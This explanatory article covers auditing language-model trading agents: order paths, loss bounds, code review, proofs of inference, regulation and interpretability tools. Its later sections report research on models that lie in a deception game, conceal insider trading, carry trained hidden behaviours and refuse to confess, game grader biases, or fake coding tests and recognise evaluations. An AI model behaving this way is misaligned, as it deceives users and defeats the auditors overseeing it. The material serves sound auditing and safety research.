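# Auditing neural-network trading agents, and enforcing rules on them from outside

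## How a language-model trading agent places an order, and what an audit must establish

A trading agent is a language model that can read market data and place trades through an order interface. Programs have traded on financial markets for decades, and many of them follow rules that anyone with the source code can read. A language model's behaviour comes instead from its weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine what a neural network outputs, and nobody can tell from reading them what the model will do with a customer's money.

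Auditing language-model trading agents became a practical matter in 2026, when several American retail brokers opened accounts to them. An audit is meant to establish, before or during use, what an agent will and will not do. How much it can establish depends on which part of the system the auditor examines, and the easiest way to see the parts is to follow a single order.

### From an instruction to a filled order

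Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the American broker's guide to its accounts for agents, gives sample instructions in plain language. One is to buy $100 of ROAR, a placeholder ticker, whenever the price falls 2% or more in a day. The customer types this into Claude, ChatGPT or another AI application, which connects to Robinhood through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to outside services.

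The harness is the ordinary program code around the model that feeds it data and carries out its requests. It assembles the model's context, which is all the text the model receives before it writes anything. The context includes the customer's instruction, a list of available tools, prices, news stories, the results of earlier requests, and perhaps notes saved from last week. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* listed ten tools in June 2026, eight of which only look something up or simulate an order. One of these eight, get_equity_quotes, returns current quotes and the previous closing price for up to 20 stocks. If it returns a current quote of $48.90 for ROAR and a previous close of $50, the price has fallen by 2.2% and the customer's condition is met.

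The network uses its weights to compute, from the context, a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The software picks one, appends it, and repeats the calculation until the output is complete. The output may be a sentence for the customer or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text containing the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. Here it could be a call to place_equity_order, with values for a purchase of two shares of ROAR at a limit of $49. A limit order sets the worst price the sender will accept, so this one can fill only at $49 or less.

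At this point the model has only produced a tool call, which is a line of text. The harness, which is ordinary code, reads the tool call, may show it to the customer for approval, and sends it to the broker as an order unless it is configured not to. *Live Trading with Robinhood*, FinAgent Orchestration's manual for one such harness, describes a default configuration in which a live run does everything except send the orders. The same weights with the same context can therefore trade real money on one server but not on another, depending on how the harness is configured.

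The broker's server is ordinary code too. It checks who is asking and which account would pay, compares the cost with the money available, applies any pre-trade limits, and passes the order on. An exchange keeps an order book for each stock, which lists the unfilled buy and sell orders by price. If somebody is offering ROAR at $48.90, the exchange matches the two orders and the trade takes place. If nobody is offering it at $49 or below, the order waits. The seller is often a market maker, a firm that continuously quotes a price at which it will buy and a slightly higher one at which it will sell, and earns the difference. Brokers send many American retail orders straight to a market maker instead of an exchange. The harness receives the confirmation and adds it to the context, and the loop starts again.

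*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, divides the same loop into perception, memory, reasoning and execution. Of the 80 studies that tested a complete system, in a simulation or on a live market, only 47 reported how the system's decisions became executed trades. Researchers seem to have paid more attention to what the model decides than to how its decisions are carried out.

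Only one step on this path, from context to text, runs on weights, but it requires considerable judgement. "Every time" in the sample instruction is ambiguous. If the harness runs the model every five minutes through a trading day of six and a half hours, the price stays down, and the model treats each check as a new occasion to buy, the model will place 78 orders instead of one, for up to $7,644, even if the code has no faults. If the account holds $2,000 and cannot borrow, the buying stops after the twentieth order because the broker's server refuses an order the account cannot pay for, but this does not correct the model's misreading of the instruction.

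### How large a loss can get

A position is the amount of an asset that an account holds. After one fill, the position here is two shares of ROAR. Exposure is the amount of money that rises and falls with the price. Here it is $97.80, so a 10% drop costs $9.78. Exposure grows if the price rises, but someone who buys shares outright can never lose more than they paid for them.

A trader who borrows can lose more than they put in. Margin is credit from the broker, secured by the contents of the account. A customer who puts in $2,000, borrows another $2,000 and buys $4,000 of stock loses all of their own money if the price halves, and owes the broker money if it falls further. Brokers try to sell the holdings before that point, but the price can drop faster than they can sell. In a short sale, the trader borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. A trader who shorts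 ROAR at $50 and has to buy it back at $150 loses $100 a share, and the potential loss is unlimited because there is no limit on how high the price can go.

How much an agent can lose therefore depends heavily on which orders the broker accepts from it. Robinhood at first let agents only buy shares and sell shares they already held. By November 2026, according to the comparison site Finder, it had added options (contracts that give the right to buy or sell at a fixed price) and cryptocurrency, but still barred agents from placing options orders that combine several contracts and from transferring cryptocurrency. Webull, a rival broker, also lets agents trade futures, where a deposit can support a position many times its size, so the same model with the same instruction could lose far more money there.

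### Three things an audit may ask

Someone who wants a trading agent audited may only want to know whether the system is built as described. The auditor would then check whether the agent runs on the model the customer selected, whether the broker's server refuses orders for the customer's other accounts, and whether the approval screen appears before the order is sent. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) lists two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic among the choices in Robinhood's app. An auditor with access can answer these questions by inspecting particular files, settings and permissions, but the answers can become outdated if the system changes after the audit. Some of the agents that Xia and colleagues survey carry their own updates over from one decision to the next, and a few of them rewrite their strategy code.

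Predicting what the agent will do is much harder. Given a context *c*, a model with weights *w* produces an output *f<sub>w</sub>(c)* (strictly, a probability for each possible text). An auditor can run the model on many contexts and record the results. But the customer's money depends on what the agent does in later contexts, which may include a market crash, a false headline or a badly worded instruction, and there are far too many possible contexts to test them all. To predict the agent's behaviour in untested contexts, the auditor has to either generalise from the tested ones or understand *w* well enough to work out the behaviour from the weights.

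Asking how much harm the agent can do at worst is a different kind of inquiry. Let *A* be the set of all sequences of orders that the code around the model would let through, *M* the set of price movements the market might produce, and *L(a, m)* the loss that the orders *a* cause under the prices *m*. The worst case is

max *L(a, m)*, over every *a* in *A* and every *m* in *M*.

The weights do not appear in this expression. The auditor assumes that the model might write anything, including the most damaging sequence in *A*, and calculates the resulting loss. For an account with $2,000 that can only buy shares outright, the worst trading loss is $2,000. For an account that can sell short, the loss is unlimited unless something closes the position in time. This method requires the auditor to know exactly what *A* contains, so the auditor must again check that the system is built as described,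 but only for the parts outside the model.

The auditor also has to decide what counts as a loss. Robinhood's agents can trade in only one account, but an outside agent that connects to the broker can read the account numbers, balances, positions and order history of all the customer's accounts there. A cap on trading losses doesn't protect against a leak of that information or against losses to other people in the market.

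In February 2026, a bot named Lobstar Wilde was supposed to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency. Instead it sent everything it had, about a quarter of a million dollars by its own account, according to Finder. An OpenAI employee had built the bot a few days earlier, given it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes", but that instruction was no guide to how it would behave. It was clear in advance that the bot could lose whatever its wallet held, but by the time of the error the wallet held about five times the starting sum.

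### Agents in use in late 2026

On 31 March 2026 the broker Public (2026) announced agents that watch the market and trade on a customer's specific instructions. FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios* describes such an agent as executing a task "exactly as defined". SoFi's Composer is similar in that the customer sets the trading rules in advance and can test them on past prices. The closer a product comes to this pattern, the less the model's weights matter during trading, because a model may help write the rule but the customer can read it before switching it on.

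Robinhood (2026) went further on 27 May, when it let customers connect outside agents that can devise and carry out a strategy. Customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July, though The Information found that they were largely experimenting and some seemed to use the agents mainly for research. By 29 September, when the company announced agents inside its own app, Robinhood (2026) counted over 150,000 customers with such accounts, and Finder's November guide puts the figure at about 200,000. According to *Put institutional power to work*, Robinhood's product page for the in-app agents, customers review each trade by default, and continuous operation, called Agent Loops, is still to come.

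The sums are small so far. On the earnings call of 27 October, Robinhood's chief executive Vlad Tenev said agentic accounts held more than $250 million in assets, according to the Chinese-language transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is roughly $1,500 an account. Finder reports that these accounts had generated over $1.6 billion of trading in total. By comparison, Robinhood (2026) reported $325 billion of share trading by all its customers in October alone. It also reported 28.9 million customers with funded accounts, of whom fewer than one in a hundred had opened an account for an agent.

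Robinhood says agents use its tools nearly 30 million times a day, or roughly 200 times per account. Roberts described this as agents "transacting", but looking up a price also counts as using a tool, and Robinhood did not say how many of the uses were orders.

Other firms also accept outside agents. According to Finder's reading of their disclosures, Coinbase gives an agent an isolated sub-account and lets the user cap its capital and the size of its trades, while Webull connects the agent directly to the customer's main account. Roberts also lists eToro and Public, although according to Finder's guide, Public keeps the AI inside its own app.

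Robinhood tells customers that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. Finder compared its terms with those of Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull and found that all five leave the risk of a bad decision with the customer. The customer cannot inspect the weights either. Much of what the brokers offer instead is containment, such as a separate account, a cap on trade size or a button that disconnects the agent. These measures can reduce the most an agent can lose, but they don't help the customer predict what it will do. If nobody can establish how a trading agent will behave in a new situation, is it enough to establish the most harm it can do?

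## What reviewing the code can establish

Firms that trade by algorithm have audited their programs for years, and two texts describe how. *Regulatory Notice 15-09* (2015), from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, is guidance listing practices that firms should consider. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, is binding on investment firms. Both address firms rather than retail customers who connect a language model to their own account, but they show what a thorough code audit involves and what it would have to achieve for a trading agent.

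### The audit of a conventional algorithm

Suppose a programmer turns the earlier ROAR instruction into a program that runs every five minutes:

```
if price <= 0.98 * previous_close and not bought_today:
    buy("ROAR", dollars=100)
    bought_today = True
```

The audit starts from a written description of the strategy. FINRA suggests that firms keep at least a basic summary of each strategy, so that supervisors and compliance staff can understand its purpose before anyone reads the code. Here the summary might be that the program buys $100 of ROAR at most once a day, when the price is at least 2% below the previous close. Whoever writes the summary has to decide how often the program may buy, and the reviewer can then check the code against it.

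Next the reviewer reads the source. The condition "not bought_today" limits the program to one purchase a day. Without it, the program could buy at all 78 checks in a trading day. Other faults take more experience to spot. A two-for-one share split doubles the number of shares each holder has and halves the value of each share. If the data service has not adjusted the previous close, the first line treats the split as a 50% fall and the program buys. The reviewer can find this fault without running the program, because one line contains every condition for a purchase.

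People who did not write the code then test it. FINRA suggests keeping quality assurance independent of development and running significant tests away from the live system. Article 7 of RTS 6 requires a separate test environment, and Article 5 requires methods which ensure that an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner" and keeps working in stressed markets. Under Article 10, the firm must also test its systems once a year at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

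When the code is readable, a few tests can cover much of its behavior. If the previous close was $50, testing prices of $49.00 and $49.01 covers both sides of the only price threshold. A tester doesn't need to try $43.17, because the source has no special case for that price.

If something goes wrong later, the firm can investigate. Article 12 requires it to know which algorithm, and which trader or client, was responsible for each order. Article 13 requires a surveillance system that can replay order and transaction data, mainly to look for market manipulation. If the firm has also archived its old code, as FINRA suggests, and saved the program's inputs, it can rerun the version that was live that day. If the program bought at 10:35, it will buy at 10:35 again. A programmer can pause it at the line that caused the order, correct the line and rerun the whole day.

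All of this applies only to the version that the reviewers examined. Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $400 million in 2012 after a faulty software release. Article 5 therefore requires firms to record the date and nature of every material change, who made it and who approved it. Article 11 requires a person chosen by senior management to review the change beforehand. FINRA recommends starting new strategies in a small pilot where feasible, and acknowledges that a reasonable programme will not foresee every failure. When a failure occurs, the firm can trace the order to a line of code and identify who approved that line.

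### Rice's theorem, and why reviewers manage anyway

No method of this kind can work for every program. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to properties of a program's behavior, not its text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever send an order for more than $2,000. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any given program P finishes or runs forever. We could disconnect P from the market and have the checker examine a new program that runs P to the end and then sends an order for $3,000. The new program sends that order only if P finishes, so the checker's result would show whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

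Code review can work because reviewers do not have to judge every program. They can send back code they cannot follow, and the firm can require short functions, loops with a fixed maximum number of iterations, and a single function through which every order must pass. If that function refuses orders above $2,000 and there is no other route to the market, the reviewer knows that the program will never send a larger order, however complicated the rest of the code is. Rice's theorem does not rule out a checker that sometimes answers "cannot tell", and a cautious firm can reject any program that gets that answer.

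The theorem isn't really the obstacle with language models either. A model with fixed weights and a limit on the length of its input and output always finishes, and it has a finite number of possible inputs, so an auditor could in principle try them all. But with 100,000 possible text fragments and a context of only 1,000 fragments, there are 10<sup>5000</sup> contexts to try. The reviewer of the three-line program could skip nearly all the possible prices after seeing from the source which ones mattered. The auditor of a language model needs a similar shortcut but can't get one from the code.

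### The same audit applied to a trading agent

The harness is ordinary code, so the whole procedure applies to it. A reviewer can establish which tools the model can use, whether the approval screen comes before the order, and whether every route to the order interface passes through the risk checks (a check can exist in the code without ever being called). Even small choices in the harness affect what the agent does. In the trading simulator described in *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), the harness treats a reply it cannot parse as a decision to do nothing. Another programmer might have made it repeat the previous order, so a reviewer would want to check how the harness handles such replies.

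The code that runs the model loads the weights from a file and does the arithmetic that produces each fragment of text. A bare version takes fewer than a thousand lines, and commercial versions are longer mainly because they have to be fast. A prudent model and a reckless one of the same design run on the same code, and only their weights differ. If the agent buys ROAR 78 times, the reviewer can trace each order back to a tool call, and the tool call back to the lines that multiply the weights. But those lines also produced every other order the agent has placed, so the trace doesn't explain why it bought ROAR.

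An agent also has no exact equivalent of the written description. The nearest is its prompt, which combines the developer's standing instructions with the customer's request. A programmer can translate a description into conditions that the computer must follow, but a prompt is only part of the context, and its effect depends on the weights. A law firm's bulletin on Mondaq draws this distinction in its summary of guidance from securities regulators, stating that developers specify the rules that traditional software follows, but nobody can fully specify or anticipate the behaviour of generative AI before deployment.

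Testing a neural-network agent also establishes less. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, warns in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that small changes in the wording of a prompt can change a model's output significantly. An agent that behaves correctly at $49.00 and $49.01 might not at $43.17, or at $49.00 with a different headline in its context.

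Changes are hardest to control when the model is closed, meaning that its weights stay on the provider's servers and the customer or broker only sends it a context and gets text back. Article 4 of RTS 6 leaves an investment firm fully responsible for software that it buys, and requires it to have sufficient knowledge and documentation to meet that responsibility. But a firm can't review a change that the provider hasn't announced, and it can't archive a closed model's weights. Providers reduce the problem by selling dated versions that a firm can specify by name. Even so, a provider could store the weights at lower precision to save money, or replace them altogether, without changing the name.

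The host, meaning whoever operates the server on which the agent's harness runs, may also interfere. According to *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025), the host can replace the model, alter what it receives, or invent its replies. The paper cites cases in which developers impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain, so the orders of such an agent may come from its developer.

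### Why identical runs can produce different orders

Rerunning the day works for the three-line program because the same inputs always produce the same order. This usually isn't true of a language model. The software normally draws each fragment of text at random from the model's probabilities, so two runs with the same weights and context can diverge at any point.

An operator can tell the software to pick the most probable fragment every time, but this doesn't always remove the variation. Computers round intermediate results, so the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's server processes many customers' requests together, and the number in a batch can change the order of the additions. If "buy" and "hold" are almost equally probable, a difference in the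 last digits can reverse their ranking. Engineers can prevent this by fixing the order of operations, which usually makes the model run slower, but a customer of a closed model can't make that change.

Even rare variations matter when an agent runs all day. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of misreading the customer's instruction at each check, and the checks are independent. A single test will probably find nothing wrong. Over 78 checks, the chance of at least one misreading is 1 − 0.99<sup>78</sup>, or about 54%.

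Nandi and colleagues ran 1,680 sessions with two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and every session can be replayed exactly. Every 60 seconds, the model received the order book, its open orders and fills, and the reasons for any rejections, and replied with new orders. The simulator saved each reply and reuses it in a replay instead of querying the model again. An auditor can use such a record to confirm what the harness and the market did with the model's replies, but not to find out why the model wrote them or how often it would reply differently in the same situation.

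The FSB says financial institutions should assess this kind of stability, including whether the same question produces different answers at different times. It describes a large international bank that developed a machine-learning model for its trading business. The bank found that the model did not consistently outperform the existing one, including on stability, and that the training data did not represent the data it would handle in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one, which did not use AI.

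### Proving which model ran

Some of these gaps have technical solutions. An auditor who has the weights can compute a hash of the weights file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. If the file on the trading server has the same hash as the one the auditor examined, the files are the same. Computing a hash takes minutes even for a large model. But a matching hash doesn't establish that the server uses that file to produce its replies. For that, the auditor needs evidence about the computation itself.

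Trusted hardware can let anyone check that a particular program, with particular weights, produced a particular output. Some processors have an isolated area, or enclave, that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to inspect or alter. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program loaded there and signs it with a key the operator does not control. The latest graphics processors can run large language models this way.

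A zero-knowledge proof can establish that a reply came from particular weights, using mathematics instead of special chips. *Show me you comply without showing me anything*, a proposal for checking financial models, explains that such a proof is a protocol that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The provider would first publish a commitment to its weights, which works like a hash. It would then attach to each reply a proof that those weights produce that reply from the given context. The weights could remain secret.

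Both methods need the provider's cooperation if the model is closed. Grigor and colleagues therefore favour a third, the notarised transcript, which works without any change to the provider's servers. The agent's host and an independent notary share the keys to the encrypted connection with the provider, so neither can complete the session alone. The notary signs a commitment to the conversation without being able to read it, and the host can later show that the reply came from the provider.

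| Method | What it establishes | Cost compared with an ordinary run | What the auditor must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | This program and these weights produced this output | About 1 to 1.3 times | The chip maker and the enclave |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights produce this output from this context | About 100 to 10,000 times | The cryptography |
| Notarised transcript | This provider's server sent this reply to this request | About 2 to 5 times | The notary and the provider |

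Grigor and colleagues published these approximate computing overheads in December 2025. They estimate that trusted hardware has a low enough overhead for everyday use, although attackers have extracted the keys from some chips. Zero-knowledge proofs are far too slow for a trading agent. A reply that normally takes two seconds would take more than three minutes with a 100-fold slowdown, and over five hours with a 10,000-fold slowdown. Even optimised systems could handle only networks up to about the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

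The notarised transcript is affordable, and Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent that produces proofs for each of its decisions. But they assume the provider is honest, so a provider that secretly switched to a cheaper model would still produce valid transcripts. Their method also doesn't stop the host from withholding replies. Identical requests can produce different replies, so a host could ask the model ten times, keep the reply it likes best and present a genuine proof for it.

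A proof of inference establishes at most that *f<sub>w</sub>(c)* was a particular text. It makes change control possible again, because an auditor who has tested a model can confirm that the same model is still in use. It provides no evidence that the text was sensible. If Lobstar Wilde had run on trusted hardware, the chip would have signed for the transfer of the agent's whole wallet, just as it would have for the small tip.

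### Proving that the orders kept to the rules

An auditor can also ask for a proof about the orders rather than the model. Borjigin and He (2025), in *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits*, designed such an audit for a neural network that learned by trial and error to sell large blocks of shares. The network, which is much simpler than a language model, had to sell 100,000 shares on two exchanges in each simulated day. Ordinary code corrected any order that broke a limit before the order reached the market. The network could account for no more than 10% of each exchange's volume in any minute, and could not offer shares at more than a small percentage (0.5% in their example) below the highest bid. It also could not trade with itself, which was easy to ensure because it could only sell.

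After each day's trading, the system would prove that every order had respected the limits without revealing the orders. The secret input is the list of orders, and the public input is the market's volumes and prices. The proof needs only a volume check and a price check for each exchange in each of the day's 390 minutes, or 1,560 comparisons. A language model needs billions of multiplications to produce one fragment of text, so this proof should take far less computation than a proof of inference. Borjigin and He only checked the trading logs directly and passed them to a mock verifier, without generating any proofs.

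Another gap is that the proof would show only that the prover knows a sequence of orders that satisfies the limits, and an empty sequence satisfies them too. A regulator would therefore need something that ties the secret sequence to the actual trades, such as a record signed by the exchange.

Even with that link, the proof would cover only one day's orders, as they stood after the correcting code had run. When Borjigin and He switched that code off partway through some runs, the network soon traded up to about 20% of a minute's volume, twice the limit. A valid proof for orders placed before the code was switched off would not have shown how the network traded afterwards.

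### What supervisors ask for

In May 2026 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global association of market regulators, published its *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026), a set of questions and tools for supervisors who examine firms' use of AI. The toolkit covers the full life of a system and extends to AI agents, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). IOSCO describes it as a non-binding, non-prescriptive starting point for inspections, so it sets no level of explainability that a trading agent must reach.

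According to the bulletin on Mondaq, IOSCO accepts that generative systems "may be difficult to predict, evaluate, understand, explain, and test". It still lists explainability among the principles for deploying AI, and directs supervisors to ask whether a firm has the knowledge and resources for adequate testing and monitoring. The answers matter more as human control decreases. IOSCO distinguishes systems that act only after a person approves, those that act unless a person objects, and those that act with no human involvement. Robinhood's in-app agents are in the first group by default, but Agent Loops could move them out of it.

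The FSB's practices are more specific about what to do when nobody can explain a model. The FSB published them for consultation in June 2026, and *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026) reported their release in October. In the consultation text, the FSB treats explainability as a matter of degree and acknowledges that sometimes neither the developers nor the users of a model understand how it turns inputs into outputs. It suggests that institutions set pass marks before testing, where possible, and repeat the tests after deployment. For agents, it recommends logs that show each tool call and intermediate decision as well as the final result.

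Where an explanation is still lacking, the FSB recommends compensating controls, such as stricter limits on the system's use, more extensive testing and closer human oversight. If these don't reduce the risk to a level the institution accepts, it should consider a more explainable system or one without AI, even if that system performs worse. For the ROAR instruction, the three-line program would do, and a language model could write it for the customer to have reviewed once. A customer who wants an agent to weigh news stories has no such substitute, because nobody knows how to write that judgement as rules a reviewer could read.

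## What examining the weights can establish

An auditor who can't find an explanation in the code could look for one in the weights. Only the providers can do this for the closed models in Robinhood's app. Much of the published research uses open models, whose weights anyone can download. Several of the studies below use one, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

### Why nobody reads the weights one by one

Reading a network's weights one at a time would reveal very little, because a single weight means nothing by itself. Suppose one number inside a network rises with the size of ROAR's price fall. The network multiplies it by −0.5, and a later step multiplies the result by −3. Together the two weights raise the score for "buy", because −0.5 × −3 = 1.5. If the later weight were 3, the same −0.5 would lower the score. Llama 3.3 70B has about 70 billion weights, so looking at one every second would take more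 than 2,200 years. It has 80 layers, and each passes on 8,192 numbers, so there are about 10<sup>313</sup> routes through the network.

Most interpretability methods therefore start from activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular text. There are still about 655,000 for each fragment of text, but they can be compared across texts. However, activations depend on the context, so the auditor still has to generalise from the contexts they ran.

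### Probes, features, circuits and steering

A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations and outputs a score for one concept. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains it with a network of three neurons. A researcher runs the network on many texts about cats and averages the activations, which gives, say, [0.8, 0, 0.35]. To score a new text, the probe multiplies each of the text's activations by the corresponding average and adds the results. Activations of [0.7, 0.1, 0.3] score 0.665 and activations of [0.1, 0.9, 0] score 0.08, so the first text is more likely to be about cats.

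For a trading agent, the auditor might collect runs in which the model misled its user and runs in which it didn't, and train a probe to distinguish them. The probe may instead learn some other difference between the two sets, such as length if the misleading replies are all longer. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic already uses probes to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user.

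A probe only finds what the auditor thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get a list of concepts from the network itself. Researchers once hoped to find one neuron for each concept, but networks reuse their neurons. In the guide's example, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", while 1 and 3 might mean "chair". A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector *h* as a sum

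*h* ≈ *a*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *a<sub>n</sub>d<sub>n</sub>*,

where the directions *d* are called features and nearly all the amounts *a* are zero. With *n* = 65,000, the output for one activation vector might be a few dozen active features. Another language model usually writes the label for each feature, after reading the passages on which it is most active.

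A feature's label may be wrong. The guide notes that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text. The sum of the features also leaves out part of the original activation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it predicted that classifiers built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data, but that this turned out to be mostly false.

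Even a correct list of features wouldn't explain how they lead to an order. Circuit tracing takes one prompt and one output and diagrams the parts of the network that led from one to the other. For ROAR, the diagram might show a "price fall" feature and a "repeat the instruction" feature both contributing to "buy". *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* explains that each feature in a language model typically combines a very large number of neurons, so the diagram can become too big to analyse. Researchers can replace parts of the network with simpler approximations, but then the diagram may describe the approximation better than the model. Each diagram also covers only one output, so an agent that checks the price 78 times a day would need 78 diagrams a day.

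In steering, the auditor changes the model's activations and compares the resulting behaviour with the usual one. To choose the change, the auditor takes two contrasting sets of prompts, such as honest and dishonest ones, and subtracts the average activations for one set from those for the other. The difference, called a direction, is then added to the activations during a new run. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which measured a misalignment rate of 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Steering can fail because the direction carries something besides the intended concept, or because a large change to the activations produces behaviour that the model would never show by itself.

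### The Secret Agenda and its insider-trading task

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried sparse autoencoders and steering on lying models, then used sparse autoencoders on a trading task. To elicit lies, they adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to secret factions. Each model received an invented transcript that stopped in the sixth round. The model was the hidden leader of one faction, and the other players demanded to know which side it was on. The game had a law against lying but no way to enforce it, and the model would probably lose if it answered honestly.

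All 38 models lied at least once. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, and Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10. The prompt told the models to play ruthlessly and care only about winning, so these lies are weak evidence that a model would deceive a customer. But they gave the researchers clear false statements to test the tools on.

In Google's Gemma 2, features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive during most of the lies, and in selected transcripts from an earlier experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and concealed its insider trading. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active.

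DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried steering more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B, but could not stop the lies, even with features at their minimum setting. In one version of the game the factions were snails and slugs, and the model still called itself a snail when it was the leader of the slugs. Turning down a banana feature did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the controls worked. Either the labels were wrong or no single feature was responsible for the lying. Bluffing in a game may also differ from the kinds of deception that gave the features their labels.

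For the trading task, the researchers wrote 149 prompts that offered a model the chance to trade on inside information. They sorted the replies of a compressed 70-billion-weight Llama into three groups: those that made the trade, those that found the trade but didn't execute it, and all others, which they counted as refusals. Most replies were refusals. For each feature they then calculated

|average activation when the model traded − average activation when it refused|

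and ranked the features by the result. On a two-dimensional plot, the trades and the refusals formed separate clusters. This happened with a sparse autoencoder for an 8-billion-weight Llama and with another for the 70-billion-weight one.

DeLeeuw and colleagues say this separates deceptive from compliant responses, but they compared trading with refusing and did not categorize responses by whether the model lied about the trade. An auditor can tell from the order log whether the agent traded. The top features included quantity fields in structured data and code for executing trades, which one would expect in any reply that contains an order, lawful or not. With 65,000 features and only 149 prompts, some features will also differ by chance. If each irrelevant feature had a one-in-a-thousand chance of showing a large gap, about 65 would show one. A stronger test would use new prompts and include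 lawful trades.

### Finding a behaviour that someone has hidden

Several teams have tested auditing methods by training a model to behave badly in a specific way, then asking an auditor who hasn't been told the behaviour to find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The auditor, another language model, questioned each version and then submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any of them was right.

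The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only use ordinary chat. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without examining any activations. It generated many varied text openings and had the model continue them outside the usual chat format. No tool that used activations did as well overall. Steering towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

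How much the activation tools helped depended on whether the model had learned its secret from documents describing the behaviour or from sample conversations. On document-trained models with the milder training against confession, the auditor's success rate averaged 46.9% with the activation tools and 40.2% with chat alone. After the stronger training, the auditor did slightly worse with the tools than without them.

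The sparse autoencoder helped in some cases. One model had a hidden bias against AI regulation, which the auditor found in 1 of 16 runs by chat and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder, where features about governance and regulation led the auditor to ask about AI policy. But with two of the prompting tools, the auditor found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs. Another model faked solutions to coding tests. The sparse autoencoder produced a feature about the format of programming problems, which was a good clue, but the auditor did not follow it up.

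Newer tools give reason for optimism. The steering method in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found about 83% to 91% of the hidden behaviours in AuditBench's document-trained models, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. This suggests that the earlier honesty steering failed because of its design, not because steering can't work. However, these are the easier models to audit, and Sheshadri and colleagues' best prompting tool had already reached 82.6% to 86.6% on them.

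In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter, a small addition to a model's weights that makes the model describe its own learned behaviour. They trained it on hundreds of models with known behaviours and attached it to the 56 AuditBench models, which were not in the training set. An auditor with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best method, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for theirs, so the lead may be closer to one point than six. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

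They also tried the adapter on a model trained to exploit 52 supposed biases in the system that graded its answers. The adapter elicited 16 of these behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but never the aim behind them, getting a high grade. This would be like learning that a trading agent buys too often and sells too late without learning why, so the auditor couldn't predict what else the agent might do.

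A natural language autoencoder is meant to reveal such causes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to turn an activation vector *h* into text, and another to reconstruct the vector from the text alone. Training reduces the average squared distance between *h* and the reconstruction. The finished systems recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. But the training doesn't require the text to be true, and the explanations sometimes contain invented details, such as phrases that never appeared in the context.

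Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested the method on a Claude model with a similar hidden aim. Without access to the training data that had caused the aim, auditors using the method discovered it in 12% to 15% of attempts. Auditors without the method succeeded in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders brought no reliable improvement. Auditors who could search the documents that had taught the model about the biases did well by search alone, so the method is most useful when the relevant training data is missing or nobody knows where to look. It also takes a lot of computation, because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation vector it explains.

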